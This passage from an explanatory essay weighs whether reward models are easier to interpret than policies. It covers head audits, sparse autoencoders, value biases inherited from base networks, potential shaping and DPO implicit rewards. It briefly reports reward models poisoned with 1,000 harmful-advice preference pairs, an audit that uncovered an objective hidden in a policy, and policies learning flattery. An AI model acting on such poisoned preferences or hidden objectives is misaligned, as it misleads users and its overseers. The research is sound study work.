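The contrast between 1 head and 18 is exaggerated. The audit's stated rule requires at least 65 per cent accuracy. Four of these five heads score below that in the middle column, but the audit still counts them as passing. On HH-RLHF, heads for depth, truthfulness and honesty scored between 57 and 61 per cent and failed, although scores that high on 800 pairs are very unlikely to be due to chance.

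Some of the low scores on HH-RLHF may reflect how the dataset was labelled. In part of it, annotators chose the less harmful response, which was often the less helpful one, so a head that measures helpfulness correctly would often disagree with them. This cannot explain why the safety head scored 52 per cent on the same 800 pairs, little better than guessing, when it scored 95 per cent on RewardBench's pairs of offensive requests and refusals.

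The results for single qualities are more informative than the pass counts. The verbosity head clearly measures verbosity, and the complexity head probably measures complexity, though only 35 pairs tested it. It is less clear that the other three heads measure the qualities they are named after. On the pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety head picked the more helpful response 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the helpfulness head. That difference is small enough to be chance, but a head that measured only safety should have been close to 50 per cent.

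The heads' scores also overlap heavily. Across 1,600 responses, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, and 25 of the 171 pairs of heads were correlated above 0.7. The auditor found that the heads' weights point in nearly unrelated directions, so the scores probably overlap because the qualities vary together in the internal state that all the heads take as input.

This overlap limits what a developer can learn from ArmoRM's breakdown of a score. If the breakdown attributes most of a response's points to helpfulness, the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish whether helpfulness or correctness mattered, because shifting weight from the first to the second would hardly change how ArmoRM ranks responses. Each head is named after the ratings it learned to predict, and finding out what it responds to requires testing it on responses that differ in the named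 quality and little else.

### The same tools in policies

Work on policies started earlier and is more advanced. By 2024, Anthropic had extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models, and researchers can download ready-made autoencoders for every layer of some Gemma and Llama models. SARM has only 65,536 features, all from one layer. Barez and colleagues also describe circuits in policies, which are groups of components that perform tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern or working out who receives the milk in a sentence about John and Mary. Neither *SAFER* nor SARM traces how earlier layers compute the features it names.

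Far more people have worked on policies, so this lead does not mean that policies are easier to understand. The known faults of sparse autoencoders also affect both kinds of network. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, duplicates, concepts split across several features, and features that change between training runs. They find it unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss, and those failures are the main reason to look inside a network.

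Researchers can struggle to work out from a policy what its training rewarded. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried to recover a reward from small language models trained on it. In one experiment, the reward came from a table that gave each word a value, such as 4 for "happy" and −3 for "sad", so they knew the true reward. In another, they trained a model with 70 million parameters to write positive film reviews, then had GPT-4 describe 50 of its features. Opinions or reviews of films came up in 21 descriptions, compared with 13 for the model before this training.

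Marks and colleagues concluded that the results did not clearly show what reward the model had learned. All their text came from film reviews, so GPT-4 could not distinguish a feature for negative opinions from one for negative opinions about films. The models were also tiny. Later work has had more success with larger ones, including an exercise in which auditors uncovered an objective that researchers had hidden in a policy.

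Policies may also contain many of the features that a reward model uses. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from sparse autoencoder features of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. On a test of truthfulness, four of the ten most important features concerned judging whether a statement is correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". Others concerned jokes and concluding statements. The existing feature for untrue statements gives some support to the idea of adjusting a wanted feature directly in the policy. But *SparseRM* needed preference data to find which features mattered.

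These experiments used different models, data and tests, so they cannot show whether reward models are easier to interpret than policies. *SAFER*, SARM and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examined reward models, while Marks and colleagues examined policies. None of them ran the same test on a reward model and the policy trained on it. A direct comparison could start with a reward model that has a known fault, such as a bonus for agreeing with the user, and a policy trained on it. One team would study the reward model and another the policy, with equal time and the same tools. The result would depend on whether each team found the fault and how precisely they described it.

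## How much a reward model carries over from its base network

Developers often build a reward model and a policy from the same language model, and only the reward model's output layer is new. Nearly all the computation behind a score happens in layers that came from the base network, so a researcher who wants to explain the score has to explain those layers too, even though the score is a single number. This is the basis of the objection that a reward model is as opaque as any other large network.

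### What the new output layer changes

Take a language model with 8 billion parameters, an internal state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Its unembedding has one weight for each combination of a token and a number in the state:

4,096 × 128,000 ≈ 524 million weights.

Removing this layer cuts the parameter count by about 6.6 per cent, to 7.48 billion. Accordingly, Zhang and colleagues list reward models built on Llama's 8-billion-parameter versions at 7.5 billion. The reward head that replaces the layer has only 4,096 weights, so 99.99995 per cent of the reward model's parameters come from the base network when preference training begins.

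This count shows how little a researcher could learn from the reward head alone. The head's weights determine how much each number in the final state adds to the score, but the layers beneath determine what those numbers represent. The count doesn't measure how much the finished reward model differs from the language model, because training can adjust every inherited parameter.

A reward model's preferences can reverse while its head stays almost the same. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two finished reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Qwen3 8B. They trained them further on 1,000 preference pairs in which the response marked as preferred gave harmful medical or financial advice. Before this training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful response higher in 799 test pairs. Afterwards it did so in 88 per cent of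 them when trained on medical advice and in more than 95 per cent when trained on financial advice. The reversal came from the layers beneath the reward head, which turned by less than half a degree although it was trainable. Puri and Prakash caution that the head may have moved so little because they trained briefly and with a low learning rate.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

The same developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When ranking answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model put "LOVE" first and the Llama model put "freedom" first. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the base networks caused this difference.

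The study tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. It ranked the scores each model gave to possible one-word answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, in different wordings. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of concern. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", are about achieving one's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", are about relationships with others.

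For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed for the negative questions, which rules out the simpler explanation that each group scores certain words highly whatever the question.

The difference, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within them. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 61 per cent of the time. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect, though by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

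The preference for agency is also only relative. Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. For Gemma-based models, the averages were five and zero.

A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was negative. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how the models score those words in general more than what they treat as good.

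If the base networks are the source of the split between agency and communion, it should appear in the language models too. Christian and colleagues checked the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. They found the same split, including the reversal, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. They also used a form of implicit reward to compare the probabilities of larger and smaller instruction-tuned models. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama than "Love" was.

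### Training two base networks on the same data

The ten reward models differ in other ways besides their base networks. For example, three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. Some runs used about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection.

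The Skywork-trained models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, were saved every 1,000 steps, and the tokens were ranked again each time. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions and then stayed roughly constant, so the preference data reduced the gap but did not close it. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

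The amount of data affected the gap across the runs, while its source made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap. Runs with larger datasets also had more training steps, so it is unclear whether the extra examples or the extra training narrowed it.

Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs may not always be enough. Reward models that another team built on Llama and Gemma still showed a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to write text and may preserve its preferences as well. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models on a third base network, Qwen2.5 3B. These favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and the gap between Qwen and Llama persisted in the largest run. With the Skywork data, the Qwen-based models'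 preference for communion if anything grew during training. This growth is hard to explain as a leftover from pretraining, which should fade. The same preference data may instead have affected the networks differently.

Christian and colleagues describe the inherited values as deeply rooted, but the values may also persist because ordinary preference data rarely tests them. If few pairs offer a choice between a response about freedom and one about friendship, even a large dataset may do little to change how the model ranks the two. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, 1,000 targeted pairs were enough to reverse a preference in reward models that Skywork had trained on 26 million pairs. Christian and colleagues did not try pairs chosen to shift the balance between agency and communion.

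Their evidence is also limited to one-word answers, and they did not train a policy to see whether the difference affected its behaviour. There is some evidence that the base network also influences how a reward model scores longer responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text written by their own base network, or by a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models do, even after the researchers accounted for the source of the preference data.

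### A quarter of the variance

The 2026 paper reports that the choice of base network accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in the differences between reward models' token rankings (R² = 0.27). This figure refers to the 2025 study of the same ten models, but that study seems to give the base network a much smaller role.

In that study, Christian and colleagues tried to predict how similar two models' rankings would be from four factors: whether the models shared a base network, whether they shared a developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each factor predicted similarity on its own. With all four in one regression, leaderboard position was the strongest predictor, and the base network was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The best-fitting regression kept only these two factors, with coefficients of 0.69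 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for the base network, and explained 80 per cent of the variance.

The two results are compatible. Considered alone, the base network is credited with everything that varies along with it, while the joint regression credits it only with what it adds once leaderboard position is known. Base network and leaderboard position overlap heavily among these ten models. The Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 31st, and the Llama-based ones all ranked between 10th and 20th. In all nine pairs of models that ranked within four places of each other, both models came from the same family. The base network probably also affects how well a reward model does on the leaderboard, so holding leaderboard position constant may remove part of the effect under study.

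The quarter therefore probably overstates the base network's influence, and the small coefficient may understate it. The controlled runs are stronger evidence that the influence is real, because their models differed only in the base network they started from.

### Values, representations and opacity

A reward model could inherit values, representations and opacity from its base network. If it inherits values, it prefers some of the same things. If it inherits representations, it uses the same internal features to distinguish texts. If it inherits opacity, its computation is as hard to explain as the base network's. Evidence that it inherits one of these is not automatically evidence that it inherits the others.

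The work on agency and communion directly supports the claim that reward models inherit values from their base networks. It measured scores and probabilities rather than internal activity, and Christian and colleagues say that finding out how the values carry over will require interpretability tools.

Two studies suggest that reward models inherit representations from their base networks. *SparseRM* predicted preferences by adding a single reward head to features already present in Gemma 2 9B. Puri and Prakash measured the angle between a network's internal states for sound and harmful advice. A larger angle means the network distinguishes the two more sharply. The angle was 19.0° in the instruction-tuned Llama model and 27.6° in the Skywork reward model built from it. For Qwen, the angles were 18.9° and 31.3°. The language models already distinguished sound from harmful advice, and reward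 training seems to have sharpened the distinction.

The preferences changed much more. The Llama language model gave the harmful response a higher average log-probability per token in 24.8 per cent of the pairs, while the reward model never gave it the higher score. The comparison is rough because log-probability also depends on wording. Still, it suggests that a reward model can inherit the ability to distinguish two kinds of response and learn most of its preference between them from the preference data.

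None of these studies measured opacity. To do so, researchers would have to explain comparable behaviour in a reward model and in its base network, then compare how long the work took and how well the explanations held up. The nearest thing to evidence is a list of problems that Nadaf expects reward models to share with language models: autoencoders lose information, patching can produce unnatural internal states, and methods for tracing a computation across many layers are still immature. Nadaf suggests that a reward model's single output may let researchers study these problems with fewer complications, but did not test this.

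### Does the score depend on the whole network?

If a reward model used only a small part of what it inherits, its parameter count would exaggerate how hard it is to interpret. For example, a language model has to decide whether "a" or "an" comes next, but a reward model reads finished text and may not need that ability. Only computation that eventually changes the final state along w_r can affect the score, so a researcher can ignore the rest.

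Nadaf describes a way to find out how much this leaves. If a sparse autoencoder approximates the final state as a sum of features, where feature i has activity fᵢ and direction dᵢ, then

r ≈ f₁(w_r·d₁) + f₂(w_r·d₂) + … + a constant.

w_r·dᵢ is the amount that one unit of feature i adds to the score. Researchers can compute it for every feature without running the reward model. If a few features had large values and thousands were close to zero, researchers would not need to explain most of the dictionary. Nadaf lists this calculation as the next experiment, so nobody can yet cite its result as evidence that reward models are easier to interpret.

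Even a favourable result would cover only the last step. A feature in an early layer may have no component along w_r and still affect the score, because later layers respond to it. In Nadaf's tests on single preference pairs, patching often had its largest effects in the early or middle layers. A researcher who traces ten important features at the end back to their causes may find that they depend on much of the network. This is especially likely when judging a response takes many of the skills needed to write it.

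SARM, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues built around an autoencoder, gives the best evidence that part of the base network is unnecessary. Its largest version uses only the lower half of its Llama network, yet it outscored a bigger Skywork model. Zhang and colleagues discarded the upper half because earlier research had linked the later layers to predicting the next token.

A good reward model evidently does not need the full depth of its base network. But the result doesn't show that an ordinary reward model leaves its upper half unused, because Zhang and colleagues trained the remaining layers on preference pairs, and those layers may have learned to do what the discarded ones would have done. The layers below SARM's features also still contain about 4 billion parameters.

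A researcher studying a policy can narrow the task in the same way, by ignoring everything that doesn't affect the difference between two tokens' logits. In either network, a short output doesn't reduce the computation behind it.

### Explaining only what training changed

Researchers could also explain only how preference training changed the base network. Some training methods make this change easy to isolate. Christian et al. and Puri and Prakash both used LoRA, which freezes the inherited weights and learns a compact correction to them. Puri and Prakash could switch the correction off to recover the original reward model, then run both versions on the same text.

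A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the internal activity of two models at once, so that they can be compared feature by feature. Each feature has one activity value shared by both models but a separate direction in each. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how much a feature belongs to a model by that model's share of the sum of the two directions' lengths. If a feature's direction has length 3 in one model and 1 in the other, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

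These shares can be biased in either direction. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* warns that one common way of training crosscoders can make shared features look specific to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the opposite bias, in which standard crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has because they do better in training by finding shared ones.

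The method also works on policies. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base language model with versions of it tuned on example answers and by reinforcement learning.

Puri and Prakash compared reward models before and after their extra training and found that the largest change may not be the important one. They measured the angle between the reward head's direction and the average final state for sound and for harmful advice. An angle below 90° gives a positive score. In the original Llama-based model, the angle was 77.9° for sound advice and 92.8° for harmful advice, a difference of 14.9° in favour of sound advice. After training on harmful preferences, the difference was 1.0° to 1.4° in favour of harmful advice.

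The shrinking alone does not explain the reversal. Puri and Prakash also trained a control model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one marked as preferred. The difference shrank to 1.2° in that model too, but sound advice stayed ahead on average. Most of the change was therefore a side effect of training on a narrow set of examples. Reversing the order of the two kinds of advice took only about two more degrees.

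Comparing a reward model with its base network can show what preference training changed, but even a perfect comparison would miss values the reward model inherited unchanged. If a reward model favours "freedom" because its Llama base did, the responsible features may look the same before and after preference training, and a crosscoder would list them as shared.

### Reusing tools built for the base network

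If the networks are so similar, researchers may be able to reuse their existing work on the language model. SARM, for example, uses a frozen autoencoder from an ordinary Llama model. Zhang and colleagues also tried the more common kind of autoencoder, which learns from every token instead of only the last token of each sentence. That version scored 71.5 on RewardBench 2, about two points below SARM's standard design and three above the version with random weights. Most autoencoders that researchers can already download are of this more common kind, so the result suggests they could be useful in reward models too.

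A good benchmark score does not show that each feature keeps its meaning. Zhang and colleagues continued to train the layers that feed into the autoencoder, so a feature that once responded to apologies could now respond to something else. They had GPT-4o write new descriptions from SARM's own activity rather than rely on old ones. Comparing old and new descriptions of the same features would show how much existing work carries over.

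If tools for interpreting the base network also worked on the reward model, reusing them would save time, but it would not make the reward model easier to interpret than its base network. The tools would work on both because the two networks are alike, and they would have the same faults on both.

### The policy has the same ancestor

A policy built from the same language model inherits the same layers and also keeps the unembedding, so its 8 billion parameters are no easier to explain than the reward model's 7.5 billion. The objection that reward models inherit their layers from a base network therefore removes an advantage claimed for them, but it doesn't show that policies are easier to interpret.

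A language model and a reward model that start from the same network can also respond differently to training. Puri and Prakash trained the original language models on the same 1,000 pairs as the reward models. They trained some of these language models only on the harmful responses and others directly on the preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of the 799 test pairs in which each model favoured the harmful response, judged by average log-probability per token for the language models and by score for the reward models.

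| Model and training | Llama 3.1 8B, financial advice | Llama 3.1 8B, medical advice | Qwen3 8B, financial advice | Qwen3 8B, medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, preference pairs | 95.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% | 91.5% |
| Language model, preference pairs | 71.2% | 66.8% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Language model, harmful responses only | 56.1% | 54.2% | 47.4% | 46.3% |
| Language model, before this training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

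The reward models changed far more than the language models trained on preference pairs, especially the Qwen-based reward models. Some of the difference may come from the measures, since a reward is read from the last token, while a log-probability is averaged over every token in the response. In the Llama language models trained on preference pairs, the angle between the internal states for sound and harmful advice also grew from 19° to more than 50°, while in the reward model it shrank to a few degrees. So an explanation of how one network learned a preference may not hold for the other, even when both started from the same language model and learned from the same data.

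## Whether understanding a reward model reveals the training objective

Even a researcher who could explain every score a reward model gives, including the preferences it inherited from its base network, might not know what training pushes the policy towards, so the third premise may be wrong. Reward functions with very different outputs can favour exactly the same behaviour, so part of the explanation may describe something that doesn't affect which behaviour is favoured. Developers also combine the score with other influences, and some train policies without any network that outputs a score.

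### Potential shaping

An agent can receive a reward at every step of a task. Its return is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

Potential shaping moves reward between steps without changing which behaviour earns the highest return. It gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

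r′ = r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take a path from A to B to a goal. The first step earns 0, the second earns 1, and γ is 0.9. If B has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0, the rewards become:

- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
- B to the goal: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4

These rewards still favour going to the goal, although anyone who read them would think that the designer wanted the agent to reach B and punished it for reaching the goal. The return from A was 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and it is now 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. Waiting at B earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 a step, which adds up to −5 after discounting if the agent waits for ever. Going on to the goal earns −4, so it is better by one point, as it was before.

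The potentials cancel because the agent gains a situation's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves. If final situations have a potential of 0, only −Φ of the starting situation remains, and the agent's choices can't change it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping of this form never changes the best policy. Unless one knows more about the environment, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy look best. Ng et al. also traced some well-known failures of hand-made bonus rewards to bonuses that did not have this form.

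Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, a learner that begins with its estimates set by the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. In the example, the potential of 5 acts as an initial guess that being at B is worth an extra 5 points. A shaped reward therefore mixes the goal with hints about how to reach it. These hints can make learning easier or harder, so equivalent rewards can produce different policies when training doesn't find the best one.

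### What preferences can settle

A learned reward may well contain such hints, because people tend to give credit for progress as well as success. Whether preference data can separate the hints from the goal depends on what the annotators compare. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows how much of the reward function each type of data determines.

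If annotators compare only complete episodes, even unlimited data cannot determine the shaping. The original and shaped rewards both give 0.9 on the path from A to the goal, so comparing complete episodes cannot distinguish them. If annotators also compare fragments, down to single steps, the data determine the reward for every step that can occur. The step into B, for example, is worth 0 under one reward function and 4.5 under the other. This result assumes that annotators make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, so that the size of the gap between two options can be inferred from how often annotators make mistakes.

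Two reward functions can also be equivalent in one environment but not in another. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. One function gives a reward of 1 in both rooms, and the other gives 2 in the first room and 0 in the second. The action's average reward is 1 under both functions, so they favour the same behaviour. If the action later leads only to the second room, its reward is still 1 under one function but 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an action's consequences have changed, the average reward assigned to it by a reward function learned from observed behaviour may be wrong by any amount. A researcher who calls a difference between reward functions harmless therefore has to specify the environments in which it is harmless.

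### Searching for the simplest equivalent

Jenner and Gleave search the equivalent reward functions for the one that is easiest to read, then plot that one instead of the original. The search adjusts the potential by gradient descent to minimise a quantity such as the average size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere, or the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth ones. The method needs only the reward function's outputs, so it works on any network.

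They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid, with a reward of 1 on a goal square in one corner and 0 elsewhere. They disguised this reward with potentials based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. The search recovered something close to the original every time. It also worked for a more complicated reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal.

Jenner and Gleave then tried their method on rewards learned from simulated demonstrations and simulated preferences. The rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy afterwards, though the goal tended to be slightly more visible. The rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. Jenner and Gleave infer that the networks had not just learned a disguised version of the right reward, and that much of what remained was error. Michaud and colleagues' saliency maps, by contrast,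 could not separate harmless differences from ones that matter.

The method looked better on mountain car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The search made learned rewards much simpler, especially one trained on preferences that already gave credit for progress. But the plots followed an expert driver's runs, and the search used the same kind of data. Along a single run, a suitable potential can cancel any rewards. On the path from A to the goal, potentials of 0.9 for A and 1 for B turn both rewards into 0. The lost information remains only in the rewards for moves the expert did not make, such as waiting at B, which would now get a reward of -0.1. A simple plot of expert behaviour may therefore hide part of the objective.

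### One response, one score

The problem is much smaller for a chatbot that writes one response and receives one score. The prompt is the starting situation, the whole response is a single step, and the episode then ends. Since the end has a potential of 0, shaping can only turn the score into

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − Φ(x),

which subtracts the same number from every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores such a constant, and so does the ideal policy. Adding c to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every exp(r/β) by exp(c/β). The normalising number Z(x) grows by the same factor, so the probabilities stay as they were. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

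Training often removes the constant explicitly. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Z.ai on its language model, describes training coding and web search agents by sampling several attempts at each problem and subtracting their average reward from each one's reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 6 become −2, −1 and 3, and so do rewards of 101, 102 and 106.

When training includes a KL penalty, multiplying the reward model's scores by a constant changes the optimal policy. That policy depends on r/β, the reward divided by the penalty coefficient, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The scores alone therefore don't show how far training will push the policy from its reference model.

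Scores for unfinished text can mislead, much as the shaped rewards on the path can. Interconnects used an open reward model to score a sentence as each word was added. "I love to walk" scored −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. With "what do you" added, the score was 2.377, and the finished question, ending in "like?", scored 1.298. If training scores only finished responses, the policy never receives the intermediate scores, so it can be misleading to read these jumps as judgements about particular words.

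Shaping becomes a problem again when a reward model scores several points in a sequence, such as each step of a proof or each action of an agent. A high score for one step may compensate for a low score on the next, so a researcher has to add up the scores across whole sequences to find out which behaviour earns the most reward.

### What a perfect account would leave out

A researcher who understood a reward model perfectly would still need to know the policy's starting point, the training prompts, any other rewards and how the training algorithm uses the scores.

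The KL penalty makes the starting point, the reference model, matter. Suppose a reward model gives one response 3 points and another 2, but the reference model writes the first 0.1 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. With the penalty's weight, β, at 1, the ideal policy still writes the lower-scoring response about 37 times as often as the other. With the same reward model and β at 0.1, it writes the higher-scoring one about 220 times as often.

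The training objective depends on the prompts because training maximises the average reward over them. If a reward model has a strange preference only on medical questions, that preference has no direct effect on a policy trained without them. The developers of GLM-5 kept the data for one stage of training roughly balanced across four domains, and studying a reward model could not reveal that choice.

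Developers may add other rewards to the main one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mentions style, consistency and length as things developers might reward besides correctness, and cites recent work from Microsoft and Xiaomi. With a penalty of 0.01 points per token, 200 extra tokens would cancel a two-point lead.

Some versions of the algorithm also rescale the scores by subtracting each group's average and then dividing by the group's spread. Scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 then have exactly the same effect on the policy as scores of 1, 2 and 6. A researcher might therefore dismiss a half-point preference as trivial even though it has a large effect in training.

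Even the software that runs the training can favour some responses over others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that if the system restarted every interrupted response, short responses would be overrepresented in the training data because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. The policy would then learn to write shorter text, even if no reward favoured brevity. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token as the policy writes it and resuming from the last one saved.

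Finally, the last stage of training may use no reward at all. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for different domains and then trained one final model to imitate more than ten of them. The objective for that stage is

w₁·KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂·KL(π ‖ π₂) + …,

where π is the final model, π₁, π₂ and so on are the experts, and each w is the weight of one expert. Training makes this sum as small as possible on text that the final model writes. *GLM-5* also ends with a stage of this type, to recover skills that the model lost between earlier stages. Any reward models used to train the experts affect the final model only through the experts' behaviour. If an expert failed to learn what its reward model favoured, or learned something else, the final model would imitate the expert.

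### A reward function inside the policy

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses preference pairs to train a policy without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy, π*, under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is far too expensive. But Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it disappears when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

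σ(β·log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β·log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]).

The remaining formula contains only the probabilities from the two language models. DPO adjusts the policy π until this formula fits the annotators' choices as well as possible. The quantity β·log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward, which replaces a reward model's score.

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become twice as likely as its reference model to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the other. The implicit rewards are +0.07 and −0.07, and the formula predicts that annotators choose the preferred response 53 per cent of the time. For the formula to predict 88 per cent, the implicit rewards must differ by 2, which requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of about 485 million. A 200-token response becomes that much more likely if the probability of each token rises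 by only about 10.5 per cent.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO loses no generality in principle. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the standard procedure at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

A DPO policy has no reward head to provide a fixed direction, so researchers have to study the policy itself to learn what it rewards. Computing the implicit reward also requires the reference model, which Interconnects describes as an awkward feature of DPO.

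A deeper problem with using the implicit reward as evidence about the objective is that every policy is, by construction, the ideal policy for its own implicit reward. If a policy flatters its users more than its reference model did, its implicit reward favours flattery, whether the annotators wanted flattery or training went wrong. A separate reward model at least gives the researcher something to compare the policy with.

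### How implicit rewards generalise

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same preference data and loss. They differed only in whether the score came from the policy's probabilities or from a reward head.

In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Ordinary and implicit reward models both learned to rank these replies perfectly. The researchers then reworded the replies without changing their meaning. The ordinary models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so training had made the implicit models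 prefer the reworded replies that disagreed.

Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step changes the score of a new response. With the internal layers frozen, an ordinary reward model raises the score if the new response's internal state, which tends to reflect meaning, is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the new response shares tokens with the training responses. For example, making "yes" more likely takes probability away from "sure", even though both express agreement.

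They also trained both kinds on larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures are the share of response pairs each kind ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
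| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed but clearly better when the domain changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining that advantage to later work.

Interconnects suggests training a reward model on the same data as a DPO policy, as an easy way to understand the data. It may help with that, but these results suggest it is not a reliable guide to what the policy learned. The reward model can disagree with the policy's implicit reward on nearly half of new pairs, and on nearly all of the pairs with reworded replies. Puri and Prakash found a similar divergence when reward models and language models learned from the same harmful preferences.

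Another experiment shows that a policy can contain a good test of success and still fail to produce answers that pass it. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to distinguish valid Hamiltonian cycles from invalid ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. It is easy to check but can be very hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3 per cent of the time and the ordinary reward model 98.0 per cent, but the language model behind the implicit reward wrote no valid routes. Training had made valid routes more likely than they were under the reference model, but they were still too rare to appear.

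### What current training uses

According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), rewards computed by fixed rules became prominent after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. Technical reports show that developers combine these with other kinds of reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model itself to judge open-ended questions, taking several votes on each. The model scored 87.0 on RewardBench with one vote and 89.6 with six. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combines automatic rules, a reward model trained on human preferences, and feedback from AI models.

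Its successor *GLM-5* describes the trade-offs among three sources of reward for general chatbot training, all of which GLM-5's training used. Rules are precise and easy to interpret, but they cover only what a developer can state as a rule. Outcome reward models, which score a finished response, give steady scores and train efficiently, but policies can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative judges are harder to exploit but less consistent.

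At least one prominent developer was still using learned reward models in early 2026, as one source of reward among several. Interpreting only the learned reward model of a system like GLM-5 would miss the part of the objective that comes from the rules and judges. Reports from two companies are too few to show how common each kind of reward is across the industry.

### Judges that write

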